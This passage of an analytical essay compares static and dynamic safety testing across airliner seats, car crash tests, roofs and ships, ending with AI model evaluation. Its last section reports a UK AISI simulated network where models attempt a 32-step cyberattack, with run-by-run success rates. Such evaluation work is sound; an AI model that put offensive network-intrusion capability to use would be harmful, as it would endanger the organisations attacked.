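- In the forward test, the seat undergoes a change in speed of at least 44 feet per second (30 miles per hour), turned 10 degrees to one side. The deceleration must peak at 16 g or more within 0.09 seconds of impact.
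- The downward test simulates an aircraft hitting the ground with its nose 30 degrees down. The change in speed is at least 35 feet per second, and the deceleration must peak at 14 g or more within 0.08 seconds.

Engineers also twist the seat's mounting rails 10 degrees out of line to imitate a damaged floor. The seat must stay attached and not bend so far that it traps people.

The forward figures fit a deceleration that rises steadily to its peak and falls away at the same rate. For such a pulse, the change in speed is

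Δv = ½ · a · t

where a is the peak deceleration and t the total duration. A peak of 16 g is about 515 feet per second squared. If it comes at 0.09 seconds, the whole pulse lasts 0.18 seconds and Δv is about 46 feet per second, just above the minimum.

A 16g seat can absorb energy by deforming, as a ductile building does, which limits the force that reaches the floor. It therefore does not need a floor nearly twice as strong as a 9g seat does. The FAA designed the dynamic standard around the floors that airliners already had. Deforming would not have helped a seat meet a static 16g requirement, because a steady pull continues at full strength however far the seat bends.

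The dummies' instruments record the loads on the spine and thighs and the acceleration of the head. Engineers turn the last of these into a single number, the head injury criterion (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5

Here ā is the average acceleration of the head, in g, between times t₁ and t₂, and the analyst searches for the interval that gives the highest result. The limit is 1,000. A steady 60 g for 0.036 seconds gives about 1,004, just over the limit. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same interval makes the result almost six times as large.

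### Twenty-one years from new designs to new aircraft

In 1981 the NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, complained that the static rule had not changed in about 30 years. It believed that many of the injuries and deaths it had studied would not have happened if cabin furnishings had held. By 1988 the NTSB had been recommending dynamic seat tests for 20 years. The FAA had rejected the recommendation for several reasons, including a lack of crash data, although the NTSB said its investigators had collected plenty.

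According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sturdier, Safer Seats on Airliners Debated* (1988), a five-year study by the FAA and NASA found that existing seats absorbed little of the shock and sometimes came loose and blocked escape routes. In December 1987, according to an FAA meeting notice, Congress gave the government 120 days to begin considering better seats for all airliners. The FAA published its dynamic standard in May 1988. The research had begun well before Congress acted, so the standard's content probably came from better data, while the law helps explain its timing.

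The standard applied only to aircraft types whose makers applied for approval from June 1988 onwards, such as the Boeing 777. A manufacturer could keep building an older type, or a new version of one, under earlier rules. The 737-600 to 737-900 went into service after 1988, but Boeing had based them on a 737 design approved long before. The FAA, on the day it issued the standard, proposed to ban older types from airline service after June 1995 unless all their seats met the standard.

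That proposal failed. The FAA called the move from static to dynamic testing a "monumental increase in sophistication and complexity" and spent the 1990s writing guidance and meeting with the industry. FlightGlobal reported that seat makers complained the head-injury limit was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to meet, particularly for some seating positions. In 1998 the FAA suggested letting airlines keep existing seats if someone could show they would hold together in a 16g crash. It dropped the idea when commenters explained how many seat models would need new tests.

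Testing for head injury made the dynamic standard more expensive to meet than the static one. The static standard's winch test depends only on the seat, so one approval would serve for almost any aircraft. In a crash, a passenger held only by a lap belt swings forward, and what the head hits depends on the distance to the next row, the video screen in the seatback and the position of the nearest wall. Airlines arrange their cabins differently, sometimes even within one model of aircraft, and each arrangement can need its own tests. In 2002, the FAA estimated that a certification programme for passenger seats cost $300,000, or $250 a seat when spread over about 1,200 seats.

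In 2002 the FAA again proposed a rule, which would have required fully compliant seats in newly built aircraft after four years and in every older airliner after fourteen. The final rule, in 2005, kept only the requirement for newly built aircraft. It applies to airliners built from 27 October 2009, 21 years after the dynamic standard for new aircraft types. UK rules now also require dynamic tests of airliner seats, according to the UK CAA's *CS 26.60 Emergency landing*.

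Manufacturers began improving their seats before the deadline. By 2002, 44 per cent of certification programmes for passenger seats were for the full dynamic standard, and 55 per cent were for part of it, usually the requirement that the seat hold together. Only 1 per cent were for the old 9g standard. The FAA explains that seat makers had changed how they built seats and saw no financial sense in running a separate 9g production line. A law for new aircraft types had therefore improved the seats in older types as well. But the improvement was mostly in structural strength, which a maker could design into every seat it sold. Head protection needed work on each cabin, and many airlines did without it until the law required it.

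### Estimates of cost and lives saved

| | 2002 proposal | 2005 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft covered | New and existing | New only |
| Years counted | 2000–2020 | 2005–2034 |
| Cost | $518.6 million | $34.7 million |
| Benefit | $409.6 million | $78.9 million |
| Cost in present value | $244.7 million | $13.3 million |
| Benefit in present value | $134.6 million | $26.4 million |

The 2002 proposal would have averted about 114 deaths and 133 serious injuries, but its direct benefit was $109 million less than its cost. The FAA made up the difference by counting passengers whom flight attendants would save. It expected better seats to leave five more attendants able to work after a crash. If each of them saved about seven passengers, the 36 extra lives would be worth $109 million. In eight past accidents, the FAA counted 13 attendants who had brought roughly 140 passengers to safety, or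 about 11 each.

The argument is much weaker in present value, which gives money less weight the further in the future it falls. Airlines would have paid many of the costs early, while the benefits would have come gradually over two decades. The gap is then about $110 million, but each life saved is worth only about $1 million on the same basis. The five attendants would have had to save around 110 passengers, or 22 each, which is twice the number in the FAA's sample.

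Airlines and aircraft makers attacked the estimates. Boeing said that accident rates were falling and that the FAA was counting lives already saved by other measures, such as warnings of approaching terrain. It called the judgement of who would have survived in a better seat "guesswork". The consultants who made that judgement had reviewed 25 accidents, dividing each cabin into areas of similar danger and then assessing it seat by seat. They found no benefit in ten of the accidents, which the FAA cited as a sign that they were not biased. Boeing and the airlines also argued that the industry would save more people by spending the money on preventing crashes.

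These commenters had a stake in the outcome, but some of their objections were right. The FAA replaced the consultants' high estimate of lives saved with the median. It also adopted Boeing's figures for certification and added weight; in 2002 it had assumed that passenger seats would add no weight. With the new figures, extra fuel made up more than a third of the cost of the 2005 rule. The supporters were mostly individuals and firms that make cabin interiors. Firms that already know how to pass a test can gain from a law that requires everyone to buy products that pass it. One seat maker, Recaro, asked for a two-year deadline instead of four.

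The case for the retrofit failed mainly because of events outside the dispute. After the September 2001 attacks, US airlines retired more than 1,360 aircraft, mostly older ones with 9g seats. That removed about 155,000 old seats, more than the FAA had expected to be gone by 2020. Fitting new seats to the remaining aircraft would have cost more for each life saved, partly because a finished cabin is harder to change than a drawing.

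The FAA's figures for the remaining rule allow a direct check of the claim about who bears the harm. The benefits exceed the costs by 2.27 to 1, but a firm that pays the whole cost comes out ahead only if it bears at least 44 per cent of the losses. Airlines bear some of those losses through damages after a crash, but many would have to believe their share was that large before they acted without a rule. The extra cost was modest, at about $126 to upgrade a seat from partial to full compliance. Roughly 4 per cent of seats also needed an air bag in the belt, which cost another $722 each, plus maintenance. Many firms still did not pay this voluntarily, which supports the view more strongly than if the cost had been ruinous.

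### From crushing a door to striking a car

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first set a static test for car doors, in force from January 1973. A machine presses a steel cylinder 12 inches across 18 inches into the door, no faster than half an inch per second. The door must resist with an average of 2,250 pounds over the first 6 inches and 3,500 pounds over the first 12. At some point in the 18 inches, the resistance must reach 7,000 pounds or twice the car's weight, whichever is less. Carmakers generally complied by putting a steel beam inside the door.

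In *An Evaluation of Side Structure Improvements*, an early evaluation for NHTSA, Kahane (1982) found that the beams helped most when a car slid sideways into a fixed object such as a tree. They did much less to prevent deaths when another vehicle struck the door. The static test has no occupant, so it cannot measure what happens in such a crash, where the door moves inwards and hits the person beside it within a few hundredths of a second.

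NHTSA adopted a dynamic test in October 1990. A wheeled barrier of about 3,000 pounds, with a crushable front that stands in for another car, hits the side of a stationary car at 33.5 miles per hour. The barrier's wheels point 27 degrees away from the direction it faces, so it moves slightly sideways as it strikes. This reproduces a crash in which a car travelling at 30 miles per hour hits one crossing its path at 15:

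√(30² + 15²) ≈ 33.5

The angle whose tangent is 15/30 is about 27 degrees, so the test gives the right relative motion even though one car stands still.

Instruments in dummies on the struck side measure peak acceleration at the ribs and lower spine. The average of the two is the Thoracic Trauma Index, or TTI(d), so peaks of 90 g at the ribs and 70 g at the spine give a score of 80 g. The limit is 85 g for a four-door car and 90 g for a two-door car, and acceleration at the pelvis may not exceed 130 g.

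Carmakers objected to the test dummy as much as to the cost. Researchers at General Motors argued that chest injuries depend on how far and how fast the ribs are pushed in, which acceleration does not capture, and GM developed a different dummy. The objection had some merit, and when the European Union set its own side-impact test in 1996, it chose a dummy that also measures force and displacement. Carmakers that sold the same car in both markets then had to pass two tests that could favor different designs.

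NHTSA expected the rule to save several hundred lives a year once all cars on the road complied. Manufacturers phased it in over model years 1994 to 1997, more than two decades after the static rule. They strengthened the sides and added padding (Kahane 2007, *Evaluation of Side Impact Protection*). According to NHTSA's history *Regulatory, Research and Technological Developments*, a 1995 rule extended the test to lighter trucks and vans built from September 1998. The static door test stayed in force alongside the dynamic test, much as the 9g test did for seats, and NHTSA kept testing roofs with a slow press.

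Using records of real crashes from 1993 to 2005, Kahane estimated that side air bags protecting the torso and head reduced the risk of death for people on the struck side by about a quarter, beyond the reduction from structure and padding. That result counts partly against the view, because the 1990 rule set no limit on head injury, and many carmakers fitted head air bags even though they could pass without them.

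The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to more than their own concern for safety. Louden reports in a technical paper that in December 2003 their trade association promised better head protection in side crashes, including curtain air bags as standard in most vehicles. Five months later, NHTSA proposed a test that would require such protection. It adopted the test, in which a car strikes a pole sideways, in 2007 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact*. Carmakers had therefore made their promise before the law required the protection, but when a requirement was plainly coming. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had also begun to publish side-crash ratings that counted head injury in 2003.

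### Published crash ratings

A safety rating lets buyers reject a weak design even if it is legal. In 1979 NHTSA began the New Car Assessment Program, which crashed cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and published the results. The legal test at the time used 30 miles per hour. The published test involved about 36 per cent more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed, so a car could pass the legal test and still do badly in the published one. NHTSA simplified the results into stars for the 1994 model year and added side-crash ratings for 1997, testing at 38.5 miles per hour instead of the legal 33.5.

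The IIHS tests for a different reason. Insurers fund it, and they pay many of the claims that follow a crash. They bear more of the loss than the carmaker does, so they have more to gain from paying for the analysis. Once the institute publishes a rating, the carmaker could also lose sales, which raises F much as a legal penalty does.

Carmakers responded quickly to the small-overlap test, which the institute introduced in 2012. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in an ordinary frontal crash and drives the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating, the top two. By 2016, the institute reported, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure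 of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

That took four years and no legislation, while the side-impact rule took two decades. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of ratings, because carmakers by then had crash laboratories, simulation software and engineers who knew how to use them. In the 1970s they would have had to build up much of that first. Ratings also depend on buyers who compare products before paying. Car buyers can consider a star rating or an award when they compare models, but airline passengers choose a flight with no information about its seats.

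### Designing to the test

Engineers who know where a crash test will strike a car can strengthen just that part. In 2016, the IIHS checked for this by running the small-overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver side.

Only one of them, the 2016 Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. In the 2014 Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Some vehicles that looked the same on both sides still performed differently, so a buyer or a rival engineer could not have found the problem by inspecting the structure.

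Seven vehicles are too few to show how common the problem was across the market, but the comparison is unusually well controlled, because the crash, speed and model stayed the same and only the side changed. The gap between the two sides is therefore a fair measure of how much the driver-side rating overstated the protection in these vehicles. The rating was not misleading for all of them, since several also gave reasonable protection on the passenger side.

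The carmakers had good reason to start with the driver's side, because every car in a crash has a driver, while the front passenger seat is often empty. The institute said it had encouraged them to improve that side first if this let them fix more models sooner, but it objected that the passenger side was still weak years later.

The head-injury test for aircraft seats has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. A manufacturer can meet the limit by moving a seat back until the passenger's head no longer reaches the wall in front. The Teamsters union and AmSafe, a firm that wanted the FAA to approve air-bag restraints, objected that the head may then strike the passenger's own legs or the floor, and that the test does not count these blows. The FAA kept the method, answering that dummies measure such blows poorly and that it thought strikes against the floor were rare.

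In response to its own study, the IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and from 2018 a car needed a good or acceptable one to earn the institute's highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated were good on the passenger side. These were different models from the SUVs in the earlier study, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly. Some manufacturers may also have acted as soon as they saw the 2016 results.

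Data from real crashes also weaken the objection. In a 2011 study, the institute found that when another vehicle hit their side, drivers of vehicles with a good side-crash rating were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Safer drivers may choose better-rated cars, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference. Still, few real side crashes match the laboratory's speed, angle and barrier, so a gap that large would be hard to explain if manufacturers had improved protection only in the exact crash tested.

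## Cases that test the four explanations

Each of the four explanations fits at least one case well. Comparing them requires cases where their predictions differ, including some in which developers kept the static rule.

### Where the explanations disagree

The view that disasters force the change combines two claims, that developers will not adopt dynamic analysis without a disaster and that a bad enough disaster will make them adopt it. One clear counterexample to either claim would refute it. The predictions of the other three views differ most clearly for a developer that can afford a reliable analysis but would gain nothing from it and faces no demand for it. This developer will adopt the analysis if data, tools and skills decide the matter, but will decline if either of the other two views is right.

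The most useful evidence is a disaster that changed nothing, a cheap method that few people used, or a test that developers could have chosen but did not. Such cases are hard to find because historians write mostly about adoptions.

This selection problem can make disasters appear to lead to adoption when they have no effect. Suppose 40 industries could each adopt a dynamic test in some decade. Thirty of them have a disaster, and six of those adopt the test. Of the ten without a disaster, two adopt it. The adoption rate is one in five in both groups, but a historian who studies only the eight adoptions will find that six of them, or 75 per cent, followed a disaster.

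Reitherman's comparison of earthquakes partly avoids the problem by including some that led to nothing new. The records of US regulators also help, because federal agencies normally publish their reasons when they reject a test that the public has asked for.

### The slow press on car roofs

The United States was the first country to regulate roof crush, with a rule that took effect on 1 September 1973, according to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*. In the test, a machine presses a flat steel plate onto one side of the roof at no more than half an inch per second. The plate is tilted 25 degrees outwards and 5 degrees forwards, roughly as the ground might meet a rolling car. Under the 1973 rule, the roof had to withstand a force of 1.5 times the car's unloaded weight, up to a maximum of 5,000 pounds for passenger cars, without the plate moving more than 5 inches.

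NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009) made the test much harder but kept it static. For most cars and light trucks, it raised the force to three times the unloaded weight and removed the upper limit, so a 4,000-pound car now had to withstand 12,000 pounds instead of 5,000. The same vehicle had to pass on both sides, one after the other, and the roof could not press on a model head placed where an average man's would be. Manufacturers had to comply in stages from September 2012. NHTSA expected the change to prevent 135 deaths and 1,065 injuries a year and to cost buyers $875 million to $1.4 billion annually.

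Consumer groups wanted a dynamic test as well. Public Citizen argued that one rollover test could check the belts, the doors and the roof together. Congress had ordered the stronger rule and expressly allowed NHTSA to consider dynamic tests. The agency called such a test its ultimate goal but would not propose one. It said no known procedure was repeatable enough, nobody had designed a dummy for rollovers, and researchers had no agreed measure of the injuries a crushed roof causes. It expected the research to take years and did not want to delay the stronger static rule.

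Test data supported the argument about repeatability. An engineering firm had submitted three rollover tests conducted for Ford as proof that the procedure was consistent. The peak force on the dummy's neck came at a similar time in each test, but on the passenger side it ranged from 260 to 5,933 newtons, a factor of about 23. The headroom over the driver increased in two of the tests and shrank in the third. The Center for Injury Research, which favoured a dynamic test, conceded that small changes at the start could produce large differences in how the vehicle moved. A regulator would have trouble defending a decision to fail a car on such evidence.

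Supporters of the Jordan Rollover System thought it solved this problem. The device spins a car on an axle above a moving section of road, so engineers can control how the roof first touches the ground. NHTSA replied that nobody knew which drop height, roll rate and road speed would represent real crashes. A petitioner then argued that extensive data showed the device was reliable and repeatable, but NHTSA denied the petition in 2010.

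The rest of the rule suggests that NHTSA was not trying to spare carmakers the expense of a dynamic test. NHTSA chose a force of three times the vehicle's weight after proposing 2.5, the level manufacturers generally supported, and it required the two-sided test over the objections of their main trade association. The static test also had some support from real crashes, in which the IIHS had found that roofs that did better in the test reduced the risk of injury in midsize SUVs and small cars. When the institute began rating roofs in 2009, it used the same slow press and asked for four times the vehicle's weight.

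The possible benefit was also limited. More than 10,000 people died in rollovers each year, but NHTSA calculated that roof strength mattered in only about 667 of those deaths. The others included people thrown from the vehicle and people whose fatal injuries a stronger roof would not have prevented. The agency expected electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, to prevent 4,200 to 5,500 rollover deaths a year. However, a dynamic test that also covered belts and ejection could have addressed more than those 667 deaths.

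The lack of a suitable dummy is a weaker reason to wait. Engineers have little reason to develop a rollover dummy until a regulator plans to use one, so the lack of one can justify waiting indefinitely. NHTSA had studied dynamic rollover tests before 2001, and in 2009 it still expected to need several more years. It removed the 1973 version of the standard on 6 July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Officially Retires Outdated Roof Crush Rule*, but kept the 2009 static test.

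Carmakers could have chosen a dynamic test all along. A separate federal standard described one in which a moving platform stops and throws the car off sideways, and an unbelted dummy must stay inside. A car that met this requirement without any action by its occupants was exempt from the roof test. NHTSA believed no manufacturer had ever certified a car this way. The dynamic test cost more than the static one and offered carmakers no added benefit, so their choice fits the view that developers adopt costly analysis only when they gain from it or someone demands it.

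Carmakers used rollover tests in their own design work, and several commenters noted that Volvo had used the platform test to develop its XC90. NHTSA answered that development work differs from an objective legal test. A carmaker can learn from a test whose results vary, because its engineers can repeat the test and use their judgement. But a legal test has to give a result that a rival laboratory can reproduce, so it must be more consistent than a test carmakers use voluntarily.

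### Ships in calm water and in waves

When a ship leans, the shape of its submerged hull changes and the upward push of the water moves towards the lower side. The ship's weight still acts through its centre of gravity. The horizontal distance between the two forces is the righting lever, GZ, and the moment that turns the ship upright is

M = W · GZ

where W is the ship's weight. In a 1939 doctoral thesis, the Finnish engineer Jaakko Rahola compared the levers of ships that had capsized with those of ships thought to be safe, and proposed minimum values. The stability code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, follows the same approach. It requires, for example, a lever of at least 0.20 metres at some angle of 30 degrees or more. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* calls the code's criteria prescriptive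 rules. A naval architect calculates the lever from the hull drawings and the loading plan, as if the ship were in still water. The code also has a criterion for severe wind and rolling, which a designer applies without following the ship through actual waves.

In October 1998 the container ship APL China met a storm on its way from Taiwan to Seattle. It lost a third of the 1,300 containers on its deck, then the largest such loss at sea, according to MarineLink's *Demystifying Parametric Roll*. France, Levadou and colleagues (2003) used model tests and calculations to confirm that the cause was parametric rolling, in *An investigation of head-sea parametric rolling*. The ship had been heading into the waves, which crews would expect to make it pitch up and down rather than roll from side to side.

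The explanation is parametric rolling. A large container ship has a narrow bottom and a wide, flared bow and stern. With a wave crest at the middle of the hull, the ends are partly out of the water and the ship resists leaning less than usual. With a trough there, it resists more. A simplified equation for the roll is

m·ü + c·u̇ + k·[1 + h·cos(ωt)]·u = 0

- u is the angle of roll; u̇ and ü are its rate and acceleration.
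- m is the ship's inertia against rolling and c the damping.
- k is the stiffness against leaning in calm water.
- h is the fraction by which the waves raise and lower that stiffness.
- ω is the frequency at which the ship meets the waves, and t is time.

A small roll grows if the ship meets waves at about twice its natural rolling frequency and if

h > 2c / √(k·m)

With damping at 5 per cent of the level that would stop the ship from swinging, h needs to exceed only 0.2. Rahola's approach uses the stiffness in calm water, so a ship can pass easily and still roll violently. The static wind check for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a similar limitation.

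The losses continued. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Parametric rolling* (2024) lists later cases in 2006 and 2014 alongside APL China. In October 2021 the ZIM Kingston rolled 36 degrees and lost 109 containers off British Columbia, according to the board's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297*. ClassNK (2023), a Japanese society that certifies ships, mentions one accident with more than 2,000 containers lost or damaged.

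IMO delegates began work on dynamic criteria in 2008 and agreed interim guidelines in 2020. *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 7), 3-7 February 2020* (2020) credits advanced computer technology with making the guidelines possible. They cover parametric rolling and four other dangers, including loss of stability on a wave crest and waves that turn a ship sideways. For each danger, the designer starts with a simple check. If the ship fails, the designer does a more detailed calculation. If it fails again, it needs a full simulation, a changed design or limits on how the crew may sail it.

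The cost therefore depends on which level of assessment a ship needs. The simple checks need little more than the hull's dimensions and loading, while the full simulation models the ship's motion in six degrees of freedom through irregular waves. Applying the guidelines also takes skilled labour. Marlantes, Kim and Hurt (2021), in *Implementation of the IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Guidelines*, drew on two industry efforts to implement the guidelines in software and discussed technical and theoretical ambiguities in the text. An owner may also lose income if the results limit how the ship can be loaded or routed.

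The loss of 750 containers from the Maersk Essen in the Pacific in January 2021 tested the guidelines. *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim guidelines* (2023), by Denmark and the World Shipping Council (WSC), a trade body for container lines, reports two calculations for the ship as it was loaded that day. The ship passed in a simple model that computed only roll, but failed in a simulation of its motion in six directions. According to the paper, the ship had rolled more than 30 degrees. Finland's *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim Guidelines* (2025) gives a measured roll of 26 degrees. Both figures exceed the guidelines' limit of 25 degrees.

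Denmark and the Council give several reasons for the wrong answer. The guidelines take their wave statistics mainly from the North Atlantic, where swells as long as those the ship met are rare. The 25-degree limit is also well above 19.18 degrees, the roll angle at which the ship's loading program calculated that its container lashings would reach their safe working load. Denmark and the Council also ask whether the guidelines should protect the cargo or only the ship. A large container ship may be unable to capsize in this way, because it would lose its deck cargo first and become more stable.

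In 2026 the guidelines were still interim and voluntary, while the static criteria remained mandatory. Finland warned in a paper written for IMO's January 2026 session that ships that pass the checks may still be vulnerable. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026) reports that delegates at that session planned possible changes to the stability code for ships with wind propulsion, and it lists no decision on the dynamic criteria.

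The ship case counts against the claim that a disaster is enough to cause adoption, although a defender of Petroski could object that APL China reached port and that lost cargo is not a disaster like a bridge collapse. Cargo owners and their insurers also bear part of the losses, so the shipowner's share s is smaller than the total suggests. Better tools made the guidelines possible, but six years later they had not led IMO to require the analysis.

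### Twelve cases compared

The years in the table begin when specialists have identified what the static rule or older method missed and end when most new products in the group receive the better analysis.

| Case | Trigger | Data and tools | Gain to developer | Legal force | Years to routine use | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings, nonlinear analysis | Earthquakes from 1906 | Records from 1933, computers from the 1960s, skills scarce | Small | Static rule accepted | Not routine after about 110 | Few |
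| US West Coast towers | None | Usable by the 1990s | Large | Optional route past height limits | About 15 | Many towers above the limit |
| Long suspension bridges | Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Wind tunnels available | Moderate (lighter decks) | Condition of federal money | 10–20 | Most |
| Air Force fatigue tests | B-47 losses, 1958 | Available | Small for makers | Buyer's rule, 1958; binding, 1969 | 10–21 | All new types |
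| Air Force damage tolerance | F-111 crash, 1969 | Nearly ready | Small for makers | Buyer's rule, 1972–74 | 3–5 | All major types, over time |
| Realistic reactor simulation | None | Ready by 1988 | Large (more power) | Optional from 1988 | At least 14 | Plants whose owners chose it |
| Airliner seats | Many crashes, none decisive | Ready by 1988 | None | New types, 1988; all new aircraft, 2009 | 41 | All new airliners |
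| Car side impact | None | Ready by 1990 | Small | Required, 1994–97 | 15 | All new cars |
| Small-overlap crash test | None | Ready by 2012 | Sales | None; published ratings | 4 | 97 models changed |
| Open-source fuzzing | Heartbleed, 2014 | From the late 1980s; free service, 2016 | Small | None | Partial after about 35 | 1,000 projects in one service |
| Car roofs | None | Disputed | None | Static test required | Not routine after 53 | None by law |
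| Ships in waves | APL China, 1998 | Usable by 2020, results inconsistent | Small | Voluntary guidelines | Not routine after 28 | Probably few |

Many of these entries are judgements. The legal dates come from the records, but the gains are estimates, except for the towers, where researchers priced complete designs. The starting years are debatable. The count begins in 1968 for seats, when investigators first recommended dynamic tests, and in 1982 for side impact, when Kahane published his findings on door beams. For roofs it begins with the static rule of 1973, and starting instead from NHTSA's request for comments in 2001 would cut the count from 53 years to 25. The shares for buildings, towers, bridges and ships are rough, and "none" under trigger means only that no single accident seems to have been decisive.

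Adoption did not require a disaster. Tower developers and reactor owners took up better analysis because it was profitable, and carmakers redesigned their cars for the insurers' small-overlap test. Ordinary buildings, fuzzing and ships show that a disaster was not enough on its own. In the three cases where a disaster did lead to routine use, a government that bought or paid for the product then imposed the method. The cases do not clearly show that a disaster followed by a mandate leads to faster adoption. The Air Force changed its rules within months of the B-47 losses, while seats took 41 years with a regulator but no decisive crash. However, side impact took 15 years without a disaster, which is within the range for bridges and fatigue tests, and the Air Force differed from most buyers because it bore nearly all the losses itself.

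Every case of routine use had workable tools first, which is close to true by definition. Cheap tools were not enough to make fuzzing or nonlinear analysis of ordinary buildings routine. Vehicle roofs provide the best evidence for the view that tools determine adoption, because the regulator had legal authority and an order from Congress to strengthen the rule, but did not require a dynamic test because it lacked a reliable one. The Soviet building code's early use of modal analysis is evidence against this view.

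Developers did the analysis voluntarily for products where they had a lot to gain, but not for their other products. The towers' engineers, for example, did not go on to use nonlinear analysis on ordinary buildings. When developers had no such gain and nobody demanded the analysis, they still did some safety work, but less. Seat makers strengthened their structures before the law required it, and carmakers ran rollover tests in private, but they chose only the parts that suited their own production.

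Compulsion explains coverage better than it explains the choice of method. In every case with complete coverage of new products, a law or a powerful buyer required the analysis. But laws also kept the static tests for roofs and ships in place, and a developer who has passed the legal test has less reason to pay for another. Voluntary adoption can also lead to compulsion, since legislators and agencies are more willing to require an analysis that industry has already shown to be practicable.

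In all twelve cases, developers adopted the analysis routinely only when the tools worked and the developers either stood to gain substantially or faced an effective demand from a law, a buyer or a published rating. This pattern does little more than restate the inequality C < s·Δp·L + G + F. It also deserves less confidence than the perfect fit suggests, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily call a gain "small" or tools "disputed".

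### What twelve cases cannot show

Each of the four factors can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, more than the number of cases. There are too few cases to work out how much each factor contributes or what share of disasters lead to a change. The cases are also not independent, because NHTSA made the decisions on both side impact and roofs, the two Air Force reforms took place in the same institution, and engineers moved between ordinary buildings and towers. Most cases are American, and all are well documented in English.

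Adding roofs and ships reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. In both cases, people asked for a dynamic test and officials recorded what they did in response. An industry where nobody ever proposed such a test would leave no record of a refusal, so it could not appear in the table. A few well-documented cases can still refute a claim that something always or never happens, so the findings that disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption are firmer than any ranking of the four explanations.

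Cases that look like refusals to adopt dynamic analysis may be adoptions that are still incomplete. In 1996, 28 years after investigators first recommended dynamic seat tests, US law still exempted older aircraft types. By 2026, the same amount of time had passed since the APL China losses, so adoption in that case may also be incomplete.

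## Dynamic safety testing of AI models and its cost

AI companies and governments can also choose between static and dynamic checks, but an AI model has no close equivalent to a set of drawings. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts during training. Researchers cannot yet predict from those numbers how the model will behave. Static checks therefore cover other things, such as the amount of computing used in training or the developer's documentation of the model.

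### From compute thresholds to randomised trials

A training-compute threshold is the simplest static check. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations used in training as

operations ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra safeguards. As with the old earthquake formula, anyone with two or three inputs can repeat the calculation, and the answer says nothing about how the model behaves.

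| Check | What someone examines | Does the model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | No |
| Documentation duty | Information the developer must publish or file | No |
| Behaviour specification | The developer's written account of how the model should act | No |
| Fixed question set | Answers scored against a key | Yes, usually one answer at a time |
| Adversarial testing by people | Replies to testers who try to provoke harmful ones | Yes, over a conversation |
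| Agentic evaluation | Conduct over many steps with tools | Yes, often for hours |
| Simulated network range | Progress of an attack through a model of a network | Yes, for hours or days |
| Randomised trial | What people achieve with and without the model | Yes, over weeks |

Several of these placements are arguable. Regulators use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer attention, not to certify that smaller models are safe, so it resembles San Francisco's plan to require peer review for buildings taller than 240 feet more than a minimum wall strength. A behaviour specification is a static document, but finding out whether a model follows it requires running the model.

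Question sets are the hardest tests to classify as static or dynamic. In their usual form, with one answer per question, they resemble a static test, such as pulling an aircraft seat with a winch. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models work for much longer and submit revised answers in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Testers usually allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The researchers allowed 5 million, and scores kept rising well past the usual limit. A question set run this way is partly a dynamic test, and its score depends on how long the model may work.

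### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnets. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

The model starts with access to one part of the network and an instruction to attack. It issues commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. When the record of its work becomes too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary that the model writes. The run ends when the model completes the last step or uses 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps the model completed.

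AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solutions, in April 2026. Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, reports that by August four publicly released closed models (whose parameters the developer keeps private) had finished the attack, the best in 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10.

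Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it counts partial progress.

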